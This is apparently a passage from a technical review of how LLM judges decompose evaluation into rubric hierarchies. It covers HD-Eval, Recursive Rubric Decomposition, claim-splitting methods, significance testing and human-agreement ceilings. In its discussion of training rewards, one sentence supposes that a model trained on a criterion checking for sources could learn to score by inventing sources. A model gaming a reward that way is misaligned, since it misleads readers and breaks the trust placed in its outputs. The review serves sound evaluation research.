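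To train these models, they paired good evaluations with spoiled versions, made for example by swapping the scores of two responses or attaching each explanation to the wrong response. They then compared HDCEval with GPT-4 and other judges on 2,994 examples that doctors had annotated. On medical knowledge questions, HDCEval agreed with the doctors about which response was more correct 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4. It was ahead on most of the 15 combinations of aspect and medical setting, but GPT-4 led on correctness in clinical reasoning, 69.2% to 67.4%.

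Much of that advantage could come from training. HDCEval was trained on more than 10,000 examples from the same collection as the test, while GPT-4 was a general-purpose model. Two ablations support this explanation. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.0% without the special tokens that tell each model which aspect it is learning, and to 73.1% without the pairs of good and spoiled evaluations.

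Neither ablation removed the hierarchy. Zheng and colleagues did not train a single model on all ten sub-aspects as a flat list, so their results don't show whether dividing the work by branch helps. It might help, because a model that specializes in medical correctness doesn't also have to learn to judge tone. But a single model would see three times as many examples as a specialized one, and some of what it learned about one aspect could help it judge another.

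The retail-writing tests by Liang and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. In those tests, HD-Eval's tree narrowly beat a fitted flat list, but the tree had about twice as many aspects.

### When aspects share parts

A tree gives every aspect one parent, but some aspects belong in more than one place. Clear references to people, for example, help a news summary's coherence because readers can follow who did what. They also help its accuracy, since an ambiguous "he" can attribute a statement to the wrong person. If a designer puts "clear references" only under coherence, the accuracy branch omits it, and if they put it under both, it gets scored twice.

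A graph allows both parents to use the same score. Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter (1995), in *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, made an early proposal of this kind for the European Commission, which wanted to compare language-processing systems built for different purposes. They called it "braided evaluation". A program for writing documents might correct grammar and also retrieve related files, and both tasks may require it to parse sentences. Evaluators can test the parsing once and use the result for both tasks. They can also compare its parsing with that of a translation system, even if the two systems have little else in common.

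Crouch and colleagues wrote about the tasks a system performs, not aspects of quality, but two of their warnings apply to both. A part shared by several tasks or aspects may not mean quite the same thing in each. One task may need only a rough parse while another needs a detailed one, so a single score for parsing could mislead. Similarly, a reference in a news summary might be clear enough for a reader to follow the story but too vague for a fact-checker.

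Crouch and colleagues also warn against assuming that a task can be divided in only one way. A system can turn a request for documents into search terms by fully analyzing the request's grammar and meaning, or simply by picking out keywords. The braid can include both routes. They add that the braid describes abilities to evaluate and need not match how a system works inside.

With weighted averages, a graph, like a tree, can be replaced by a flat list that gives the same total. Suppose accuracy and coherence each have half the total weight and two equally weighted parts, and "clear references" is a part of both. Clear references gets a weight of 0.25 through each parent, or 0.5 altogether, and the other two parts get 0.25 each. A flat list with those three weights would give the same total. The graph does make it easy to see that one aspect has half the total weight. Scoring that aspect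 once, instead of separately under each parent, also saves a judgment, but any error in the score then affects both branches, whereas two separate scores might have errors that partly cancel.

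## What would make one hierarchy the best, and can it be found?

Calling a hierarchy "optimal" means little until someone specifies what it should achieve. For an LLM judge of news summaries, there are at least five reasonable aims:

- human agreement at a fixed cost: the scores follow human ratings as closely as possible for a given number of model calls;
- least error: the scores are as close as possible to the correct ones, which may differ from the raters' scores;
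- coverage: the aspects include everything that matters to quality;
- ease of explanation: a writer can see which aspect cost points, and why;
- value as a training reward: a model that trains on the scores gets better at the task.

These aims can conflict. Suppose one hierarchy ranks every summary correctly but scores each one a point too low, while another makes random errors of half a point. The first has perfect rank correlation with the correct scores, but the second has only a quarter of the squared error. The first is therefore better for an editor who wants the best summary of the day, and the second is better for an editor who rejects anything below 3.

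Making a hierarchy's scores easier to explain can reduce their agreement with human ratings. HD-Eval's scores matched SummEval's human ratings more closely with a neural network than with linear regression, but only the regression gives each aspect a fixed weight that an editor could show to a writer. Covering more aspects can also reduce agreement, because each added aspect brings its own scoring errors.

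A criterion that measures quality well can still be a bad reward for training. In summaries that people write, naming a source for each figure may correlate with careful work, so a criterion that checks for sources would improve agreement. A model trained on that criterion could learn to earn the same point by inventing sources.

### Paying for each extra score

One way to settle such conflicts is to penalize each hierarchy for the effort it requires. HD-Eval's Pearson correlation on SummEval was 0.576 with 4 aspects, 0.611 with 16 and 0.617 with 25. The table subtracts an invented penalty from these correlations for each score the judge has to give.

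| Price per score | 4 aspects | 16 aspects | 25 aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.605 |
| 0.001 | 0.572 | 0.595 | 0.592 |
| 0.003 | 0.564 | 0.563 | 0.542 |

Each tree is the best of the three at one of these prices, although the judge and the summaries are the same throughout.

Psychologists have studied a similar trade-off in planning. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans a route by choosing subgoals, such as a familiar café on the way to the post office. Each plan is scored by adding the number of steps it takes to the effort of finding it. The best set of subgoals gives the lowest average score over all the trips the person might make.

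In one example, the planner uses breadth-first search, which examines nearby squares of a grid before distant ones. It examines 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best subgoal. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of squares within reach, so two searches of half the length examine about half as many squares in total as one full-length search.

Splitting the route doesn't help with every planner or on every map. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) shows that a subgoal makes a random walk less efficient, because the walk would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. On one map in the 2020 paper, no set of subgoals was better than planning without any, even with breadth-first search. People in an earlier experiment had overwhelmingly chosen the bottlenecks on that map as places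 for a bus stop, which suggests that a natural-looking split need not save effort.

The 2022 paper also tested 806 people on 30 maps. This model fitted their choices better than two rival theories of how people ought to split tasks did, but a simple heuristic fitted best: choose the points that lie on the largest number of shortest paths.

This is a model of planning, where a bad subgoal only wastes effort because a route through the café still reaches the post office. In evaluation, a bad set of aspects can produce the wrong verdict. But the best way to split an evaluation probably also depends on the judge, and some judges may do best not to split it at all.

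### A test for splitting annotation tasks

Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, propose a condition for splitting annotation, the work of marking up texts, for example by labeling every name as a person or a place. They define the "inferential load" of a task as a weighted sum:

load = w₁ × new entities to identify + w₂ × possible outputs + w₃ × units of text to read + w₄ × categories to consider

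A project should split a task if the parts together have no more load than the whole.

Suppose an annotator has to find the names in a text of 100 words and 600 characters. The text has 5,050 possible spans (runs of consecutive words), and each may or may not be a name, so there are 2⁵⁰⁵⁰ possible outputs. The annotator could instead mark one character in each name and leave finding its start and end to a second step. The first step has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible outputs, and the second adds very few. Splitting further can waste effort, since with 20 names and 10 types, asking a separate yes-or-no question for every pairing of name and type would take 200 questions.

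The formula also works for aspect scores, although Gandhi and Strubell don't use it that way. If a judge scores a summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects in a single call, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sets of scores. Four separate calls have 5 possible outputs each, or 20 altogether, but the judge has to read everything four times. If the article and summary have 300 words in total, separate calls reduce the load when 605w₂ exceeds 900w₃, which means that one more possible output must add more than about 1.5 times as much load as one more word.

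That result depends on how one counts outputs. If load grew with the logarithm of the number of outputs, the single call and the four calls would be equal on this term, because log 625 is four times log 5. The extra reading would make the four calls worse. In Gandhi and Strubell's examples, numbers like 2⁵⁰⁵⁰ outweigh the other terms at any plausible weights, but Gandhi and Strubell don't measure the weights.

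Gandhi and Strubell's timed experiments also provide limited evidence. Annotators marked mentions of people and things almost twice as fast as they did the full task, which included linking mentions of the same thing, but part of a task should take less time than the whole. Gandhi and Strubell also point out that their model treats labels as indivisible, so it can't capture any effort that a hierarchy of labels might save. It therefore can't show whether a tree of aspects is easier to use than a flat list.

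### How many hierarchies are there?

With four aspects, there are 26 possible hierarchies:

- 1 flat list;
- 6 with one pair grouped and the other two aspects on their own;
- 3 with two pairs;
- 4 with three aspects in one group;
- 12 with three aspects in one group and two of those three grouped again.

Five aspects can form 236 hierarchies, ten can form about 282 million, and the 25 in HD-Eval's SummEval tree can form more than 10³². These counts ignore weights and the order of branches, and they exclude groups with only one branch. Someone must also decide which aspects to include. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten aspects from a pool of 20, which raises the number of possible ten-aspect hierarchies to about 52 trillion.

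A fixed set of aspects can be arranged into only finitely many of these hierarchies. Given a fixed way of combining the aspects and a single numerical aim, one hierarchy must therefore be the best or tie for best. This result is trivial, because the best one may still do worse than a holistic judgment, or may be the flat list of aspects itself.

The search is also sometimes easier than the number of possible trees implies. If every step is a weighted average, every hierarchy reduces to a flat list, and only the weights need to be found. If the true rule were known exactly, the separability tests could identify its groups without trying every tree. The search is hard when the rule is unknown, the scores are noisy, and the steps are not weighted averages.

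### How pruning can discard the right branch

Practical methods avoid most of the search by growing a tree one step at a time. HD-Eval, for example, splits only the aspects that most affect its aggregator's output. This greedy search can miss the best tree even with unlimited data and no scoring errors.

Suppose people like useful detail (x) in a summary and dislike padding (y), so the human score is x − y. The judge first scores a broader parent aspect, "amount of detail", as x + y. The table shows four equally common kinds of summary.

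| Useful detail (x) | Padding (y) | Judge's parent score (x + y) | Human score (x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The parent score has no correlation with the human score because, when x and y are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of x + y with x − y is the variance of x minus the variance of y, which is zero. A search that tests only the parent will discard it and never try its children, although x and y together determine the human score exactly.

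Splitting every aspect once before deciding what to prune would solve this case, but it would take more calls. The same problem can still occur one level lower. If the human score is a − b + c − d and the two children are a + b and c + d, both children look useless as well, and only the grandchildren predict the score.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

A method from Meta decides what to split without using human scores, so it avoids this trap. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, call it Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). It writes a new rubric for each request:

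1. A language model reads the request and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes yes-or-no criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad, and the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. One filter removes criteria that prefer an answer from the weaker Llama 3 8B to one from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that contradict or largely repeat existing ones, with 70% shared meaning as the threshold for repetition.
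4. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. RRD gives each criterion a weight, and an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it satisfies.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

The theory behind RRD treats each criterion as a weak vote on which of two answers is better. Let μ be the list of the criteria's average leanings towards the better answer, Σ the covariance matrix of their errors, and w their weights. Shen and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

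exp(−(w·μ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

They assume that every criterion favors the correct judgment on average, that very large errors are rare, and that no two criteria have perfectly correlated errors. For m equally good criteria with equal weights, the bound becomes exp(−mμ²/(2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))), where μ is now how strongly a single criterion favors the correct judgment on average, σ² is its error variance and ρ is the correlation between errors. As in the earlier variance formula, extra criteria help less when their errors are correlated.

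The bound is very loose. If 21 independent criteria each pick the better answer 60% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 17% of the time, but the bound only guarantees an error rate below about 65%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, no number of criteria brings the bound below 92%. The bound is useful for suggesting what a good rubric needs, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. It also applies to whatever criteria the search has found, so it doesn't prove that they are the best ones.

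The best weights depend on μ, which is hard to measure without human verdicts. RRD instead estimates Σ from unlabeled answers and makes the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2) times a list of ones. These weights, which Shen and colleagues call "whitened uniform", reduce double counting but don't remove it. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, two of them near copies of each other and the third independent. Equal weights give the copies 67% of the total, RRD's weights give them 59%, and a tree with both copies in one branch gives them 50%. If all three criteria are equally informative, 50% also minimizes the bound. RRD's weights are a cautious choice when nobody knows which criteria are most informative.

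### RRD's results as a judge

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on 350 JudgeBench pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, and on 10,200 human preferences from PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). The table shows how often each judge chose the better or preferred answer. "Chasing the Tail" is an earlier method that refines rubrics to tell high-quality answers apart.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
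|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Chasing the Tail | 67.6% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights from the language model | 72.4% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| RRD, whitened uniform weights | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

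Rubrics written from the request alone did worse than guessing on JudgeBench, perhaps because two answers often met the same number of criteria, so neither was preferred. RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3%, but only part of that gain came from splitting. Showing the model sample answers brought accuracy to 66.8%, splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, and the weights added another 3.3. The evidence for splitting and filtering is stronger on PPE, where they added 6.5 points for GPT-4o across a much larger set of comparisons.

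Accuracy on JudgeBench also depended on which model wrote the sample answers. It was 72.4% when they all came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and Gemini may simply have gotten more of them right. The instructions for writing rubrics forbid criteria that answer the question, but they also recommend ones like "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". Some of Gemini's correct answers could therefore have reached the judge through the rubric. Showing Gemini's answers to a judge without a rubric would have been a useful control.

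More searching didn't reliably improve the rubric. With equal weights, accuracy was 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3% when the search stopped after 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejections. With whitened uniform weights, it stayed between 71.4% and 73.3%. With 350 pairs, differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the search is approaching an optimum.

One published example shows how extra coverage can make a rubric worse. A user wanted an email selling website speed improvements to online shops, "as short as possible". The initial seven criteria included a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical detail. Only one of the final 30 criteria is about brevity, and another rewards naming techniques such as caching. An email that satisfied them all would be long and technical. Two criteria reward mentioning better search rankings, a repetition the filter should have caught.

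RRD's final rubric is a flat list, and the judge applies each criterion separately. RRD uses the hierarchy to find aspects, as HD-Eval does, but not to combine their scores. The results are therefore evidence that recursive splitting can produce useful criteria, but they don't test whether a judge should use a hierarchy when evaluating.

### RRD as a training reward

Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 requests from real users. The reward rose by about 150–160% for Qwen and 55–60% for Llama, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare because each method measured progress with its own rubric, and a lower starting reward leaves more room to rise. A reward that starts at 0.3 can more than triple before reaching the maximum of 1, while one that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 25%.

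Tests with separate rubrics are more informative. BiGGen Bench covers general tasks, and HealthBench-Hard covers difficult medical conversations.

| Reward used in training | Qwen, BiGGen | Llama, BiGGen | Qwen, HealthBench-Hard | Llama, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Best method other than RRD | 79.2 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 47.5 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
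| RRD, weights from the language model | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| RRD, whitened uniform weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

RRD with whitened uniform weights was the best reward in all four cases, beating the best other method by 1.8 to 3.8 points. Of the other two versions, the one with weights from the language model was more accurate as a judge than the one with equal weights on both JudgeBench and PPE, but models trained with it did slightly worse on BiGGen Bench.

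### Finding the best size for a claim

Fact-checking researchers have treated splitting more explicitly as an optimization problem. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* looks for the way of splitting claims that makes a given checker most accurate. It formulates this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization is nested inside another, and notes that such problems are strongly NP-hard. This means no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently, though particular cases may be easier.

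The best number of facts to include in a claim depends on the model checking it. With evidence retrieval, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims containing one fact, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four.

The paper's method, DyDecomp, learns when to split a claim and when to stop. Its reward is the change in the checker's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities the checker gives to "true" and "false". DyDecomp uses confidence because the newly split claims have no correct labels. On longer claims from Perplexity's AI, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12.

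On claims from ChatGPT, DyDecomp optimized confidence rather than accuracy. The paper reports higher confidence with "only negligible improvements in accuracy", but its table is less favorable. In all six comparisons on claims with two or four facts, DyDecomp had the highest confidence of the five methods, but in five it had the lowest accuracy. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.887 for the best method.

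Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, instead reward accuracy directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split claims, using as its reward an equally weighted sum of correct formatting, the checker's accuracy, and a language model's rating of the smaller claims. The rating covers, among other things, whether each claim makes sense on its own and adds nothing to the original.

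The trained model's macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) averaged 71.75% over six tests. That was 5.84 points higher than DyDecomp's score, but DyDecomp used a different checker. It was 1.99 points higher than the score for VeriScore's prompt with the same base model and checker. The trained model produced an average of 8.1 smaller claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FactScore and 1.7 for DyDecomp.

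Magomere and colleagues show that one method can improve on earlier ones while producing claims that people rate highly, and they conclude that accuracy and the quality of the split "need not be traded off". But their results don't show that the most accurate split is also the one people would rate highest. Their reward also gives the two aims equal weight, which is itself a choice about how to balance them.

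## What evidence would show that a hierarchy is optimal?

Once researchers have chosen an aim, they can test whether a hierarchy is optimal for it, but each part of the claim needs its own experiment. They need verdicts from human readers to test whether the task splits into aspects and whether those aspects form groups. Testing whether a hierarchy is the best way to evaluate requires comparing it with rival methods.

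### Testing the structure of people's verdicts

To test whether a task can be fully decomposed into a list of aspects, researchers can look for pairs of outputs that careful raters score the same on every aspect. If other readers reliably prefer one output in such a pair, the list leaves something out. If readers show no reliable preference in any pair, that is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a missing aspect may hardly vary among the outputs tested.

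To test a group of aspects, an experimenter has to construct outputs in which the aspects vary independently. Suppose a proposed tree for news summaries groups consistency and relevance under "content". The experimenter plans two summaries of the same article. Summary A covers the main events but gets a date wrong, while summary B has every fact right but dwells on a minor detail. The experimenter writes each in both clear and clumsy prose. Readers say whether A or B is better overall, once with both in clear prose and once with both in clumsy prose. If content is separable, a reader who prefers A in clear prose will also prefer it in clumsy prose.

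Only a reversal of preference counts against the group. If A wins 70% of the comparisons in clear prose and 55% in clumsy prose, the clumsy prose may just have made the difference harder to notice. A change from 62% to 38% would be a reversal. With 100 independent readers for each kind of prose, the standard error of each share is about 5 percentage points, so 62% and 38% are both more than two standard errors from an even split.

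Each reader should also judge several similar pairs, because the group's majority preference can reverse even when no individual reader's preference does. Suppose half the readers choose A 90% of the time in clear prose and 55% in clumsy prose, while the other half choose it 40% and 10% of the time. The overall share choosing A falls from 65% to 32.5%, although every reader still favors the same option. That result would refute the tree as a model of the group's verdicts, but not as a model of any one reader's.

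If each of the four aspects has three levels, there are nine pairs of contents in which one is better on consistency and the other on relevance. The preference between any other pair can't reverse as long as improving an aspect never makes a summary worse. The writing also has nine combinations of levels, so testing every pair with every combination takes 81 comparisons per article. Pairs of nearly equal quality are the most useful, because a small change in the trade-off is enough to reverse the preference. Separate raters should check that the rewriting didn't change the content, since clumsy wording can obscure a fact.

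A reliable reversal in a group of aspects rules out every hierarchy that contains that group, but no others. Four aspects can form ten groups of two or three, and every hierarchy except the flat list contains at least one of them. An experimenter would therefore need a reversal in each of the ten groups to rule out every hierarchy but the flat list.

### Controls for the value of the tree

Even if a tree fits people's verdicts, an LLM judge may do as well without one. Four comparisons would help show where any advantage of a tree comes from.

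| Control | Explanation of the tree's advantage if the control does equally well |
|---|---|
| The same aspects as a flat list, with no parents in the prompts | The choice of aspects, not their arrangement |
| The same aspects with the parents shuffled | Extra context or grouping of any kind |
| Repeated holistic scores with an equally flexible fitted aggregator | Averaging, finer scores and fitting |
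| Holistic judging with equal computation | More reading and reasoning |

The shuffled tree should keep the original tree's shape, with children assigned to parents at random and the aggregator refitted. A single shuffled tree could score well or badly by luck, so the original tree should be compared with several. If the arrangement makes no difference, the original tree has a 1 in 21 chance of outscoring all of 20 shuffled trees.

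Equal computation should mean equal numbers of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), because one call with long reasoning can use as many tokens as 25 short calls. Rao and Callison-Burch reran their judges at high reasoning effort, and a test of hierarchies should also run a judge that gives one overall verdict at that setting.

Two recent papers include some of these comparisons. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) turns each rubric into an explicit graph before any responses arrive. It is designed to test whether gains come from the graph rather than from direct scoring or flat aggregation. The cleanest test uses the same aspect scores for the graph and the flat list, so that only the combining rule differs.

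*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tests LLM judges on responses constructed from rubric trees. In one version, the judge first picks the branches that seem to contain a problem and then checks only the criteria in those branches. This did no better than checking every criterion separately, with either of two judge models. If the judge skips a branch that contains a problem, it misses that problem. The paper concludes that the hierarchy is more useful as context for judging a criterion than for deciding which criteria to skip.

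A result from one tree and one judge is weak evidence about hierarchies in general. Several people and models should write trees without seeing the test data, and several judges should use each tree. The test should also include new tasks, as well as articles and systems that were not used to fit the aggregator. If researchers split SummEval's summaries at random, both halves will contain summaries from the same 16 systems and of nearly all the same articles. An aggregator could then score well by learning patterns specific to those systems.

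### Was HD-Eval's third layer a real improvement?

Adding a third layer raised HD-Eval's average Pearson correlation on SummEval from 0.611 to 0.617. Liu and colleagues report a significance test for replacing the fitted aggregator with a plain average, but not for removing a layer.

HD-Eval's test half contains about 800 of the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which has 16 summaries for each of 100 articles. The standard error of a correlation r from n independent summaries is roughly (1 − r²)/√n, which is 0.022 here. If the two versions had scored different summaries, the standard error of the gap between their correlations would be √2 times as large, or 0.031, which is about five times the gap.

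However, both versions scored the same summaries, and they share 16 of their aspects. If a summary happens to be easy or hard to score, both correlations tend to move together, and much of that variation cancels in the difference. Let q be the correlation between the two versions' predictions. If both versions correlate with the human scores at about r, the variance of the gap is approximately

(1 − q)(2 − (3 − q)r²)/n

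HD-Eval's q isn't published, so the table shows several possible values of it. The table also shows how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.006 at the usual 5% significance level.

| q | Standard error of the gap, 800 summaries | Summaries needed, if independent | Articles needed, with 16 related summaries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 26,300 | 4,100 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 13,400 | 2,100 |
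| 0.98 | 0.006 | 5,400 | 840 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 2,700 | 420 |

The figures in the last column are larger than the independent figures imply because summaries of the same article are related. For example, if an article is confusing, the judge may misread all 16 of its summaries in the same way. The column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 within an article between the summaries' contributions to the gap. With that correlation, 800 summaries from 50 articles are equivalent to 800/(1 + 15 × 0.1) = 320 independent ones.

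These figures are for one aspect, while 0.611 and 0.617 are averages over four. If the gaps for the four aspects varied independently, a quarter of the data would be enough, but even the most favorable row would then need about 106 articles, slightly more than SummEval has. The second layer's gain of 0.035 is more convincing because it is about two and a half standard errors, with q at 0.95 and the same allowance for related summaries.

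More articles wouldn't solve every problem, because summaries by the same system are also related. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied this with an automatic metric on SummEval. They repeatedly split the systems and articles in half, computed a 95% confidence interval from one half by resampling it at random with repeats allowed, and checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half. It did 73% of the time when they resampled only articles or only systems, and 93% of the time when they resampled both.

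Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for comparing two methods. For HD-Eval, one would put the two versions' scores on the same scale, swap them at random for about half the summaries, and recompute the gap. The p-value is the share of these random gaps, over thousands of repetitions, that are at least as large as the real one. Swapping all the scores for an article together is a useful check because it preserves the relation between that article's summaries. In a simulation on SummEval, the permutation test detected real differences more often than the alternatives. Williams' test, a standard formula for comparing two correlations with the same target, detected almost none.

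None of these methods accounts for variation in training. A neural network can give slightly different results when its training starts from different random values, so each version also needs several training runs.

### The human ceiling

Disagreement among human raters limits how strongly any judge can correlate with their scores. If three raters correlate with one another at r, and their errors are independent, a judge that matched the true consensus exactly would correlate with their average at √(3r/(1 + 2r)). For SummEval's experts, this gives ceilings of 0.92 for coherence, 0.98 for consistency, 0.94 for fluency and 0.88 for relevance. The real ceilings may be lower, because experts who had seen one another's scores may share errors that the formula counts as true quality. HD-Eval's correlations, from 0.58 to 0.67, are too far below these ceilings for them to explain why the third layer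 added so little.

A single person wouldn't reach the ceiling either, so it also helps to compare a judge with individual raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes the "alt-test", which leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how close that person and the LLM judge each come to the remaining annotators. Suppose three experts give a summary 4, 4 and 2, and the LLM gives it 4. The LLM is closer than the third expert to the other two, but it ties with the first expert when that expert is left out, because both gave a 4.

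The LLM beats an annotator if it does at least as well often enough, with an allowance for its lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half the annotators. Without examples in the prompt, none of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on SummEval as a whole. Most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on the other two aspects. With four scored examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini beat more than half the experts on average.

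The alt-test's measure for comparing judges can be misleading on SummEval. Mistral 7B's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.12, against 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was 62% of the time, against 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced scores. Most SummEval summaries have nearly full marks for consistency and fluency, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would often match the experts without telling good summaries from bad. A comparison between a tree and a holistic judge should therefore report correlation as well.

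*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people rated different items. The test replaces one human rating per item with the LLM's and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.70 among people, disagreement is 0.30, so alpha may fall to 0.67. The LLM passes only if a larger fall can be ruled out at the 5% significance level. About 100 items are often enough.

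Passing either test shows that an LLM can stand in for a human rater. Passing is evidence for a hierarchy only if the same LLM does worse on the same items without the hierarchy.

### Circular labels

SummEval has no overall human score. A researcher who needs one might average the four aspect scores, but then the task splits into those aspects by construction, and a judge that averages aspect scores already uses the right formula.

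Suppose an editor's real verdict on a summary is the lowest of its four aspect scores. One summary scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another scores 3 on everything. The editor prefers the second, by 3 to 1, but averaging the scores puts the first ahead, by 4 to 3. Testing judges against the averaged label would therefore count a judge that averages its aspect scores as right and a holistic judge that agrees with the editor as wrong.

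One group of people should give overall verdicts without seeing the list of aspects, and another should score the aspects, so that the two kinds of judgment are independent. The essay data that Huynh and colleagues used were collected this way. In their instruction-following data, the same experts gave both kinds of judgment, so one may have influenced the other.

Using separate groups still leaves some choices about the target, as Zhang showed when the results reversed under hand-made labels. Researchers should choose the standard before comparing methods, and report whether a different method does best under another reasonable standard.

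### Three grades of "optimal"

Showing that a hierarchy is the best of those tried requires a fair comparison on data that wasn't used to choose it. If 20 hierarchies were equally accurate and each pair's predictions correlated at 0.98, the highest scorer on 800 independent summaries would still beat the average by about 0.007 by chance. HD-Eval gained less than that from its third layer.

Researchers often try far more than 20 versions. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 models on German student responses. LLMs passed the alt-test on 90 of 103 grading criteria, and replacing one human rater with the best-performing configuration maintained or improved agreement on 91. Someone who had to choose a configuration before seeing the ratings might do worse. Omar and colleagues found that 71 of 201 judge-dataset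 pairings passed under the default prompting method, but 95 passed when each judge used its best method.

Showing that a hierarchy is within a known margin of the best also requires an upper limit on what the alternatives could achieve. The human ceiling provides that limit for all methods. If a tree reached a correlation of 0.90 on coherence and the ceiling were 0.92, no method could improve on it by more than 0.02. With the same ceiling, HD-Eval's correlation of 0.668 would leave room for an improvement of about 0.25.

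Researchers can set a tighter limit on how far a hierarchy falls short of the best if they make a narrower claim. With only four aspects, they can fit all 26 possible hierarchies to the same aspect scores without collecting more judgments. If confidence intervals adjusted for multiple comparisons show that no other hierarchy does better than the chosen one by more than 0.02, the chosen one is within 0.02 of the best of the 26, given the kind of rule used at each branch.

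For larger sets of aspects, a very flexible aggregator can estimate the best that any rule could do with the same scores, if there are enough human ratings to fit it. If a holistic judge clearly beats that estimate on new data, that is strong evidence that no tree built on those scores is optimal, though a tree with different aspects might still beat the judge.

Showing that a hierarchy is the best possible method requires a mathematical argument as well as data, because no experiment can try every set of aspects, every tree and every other method. The easiest case would be an exam whose regulations define the final mark by a two-level formula. A tree that follows the formula gives the correct mark whenever the aspect scores are correct. But examiners and LLM judges make errors, so a proof would also need an accurate model of those errors and would have to show that no other method handles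 them better.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the optimal judge under the alt-test always gives the average of the human ratings. That average includes the rating of the person left out, which a judge given only the text has no access to. The theorem places no condition on how the judge produces its scores, so a holistic judge that gave the same scores as a tree would be equally optimal.
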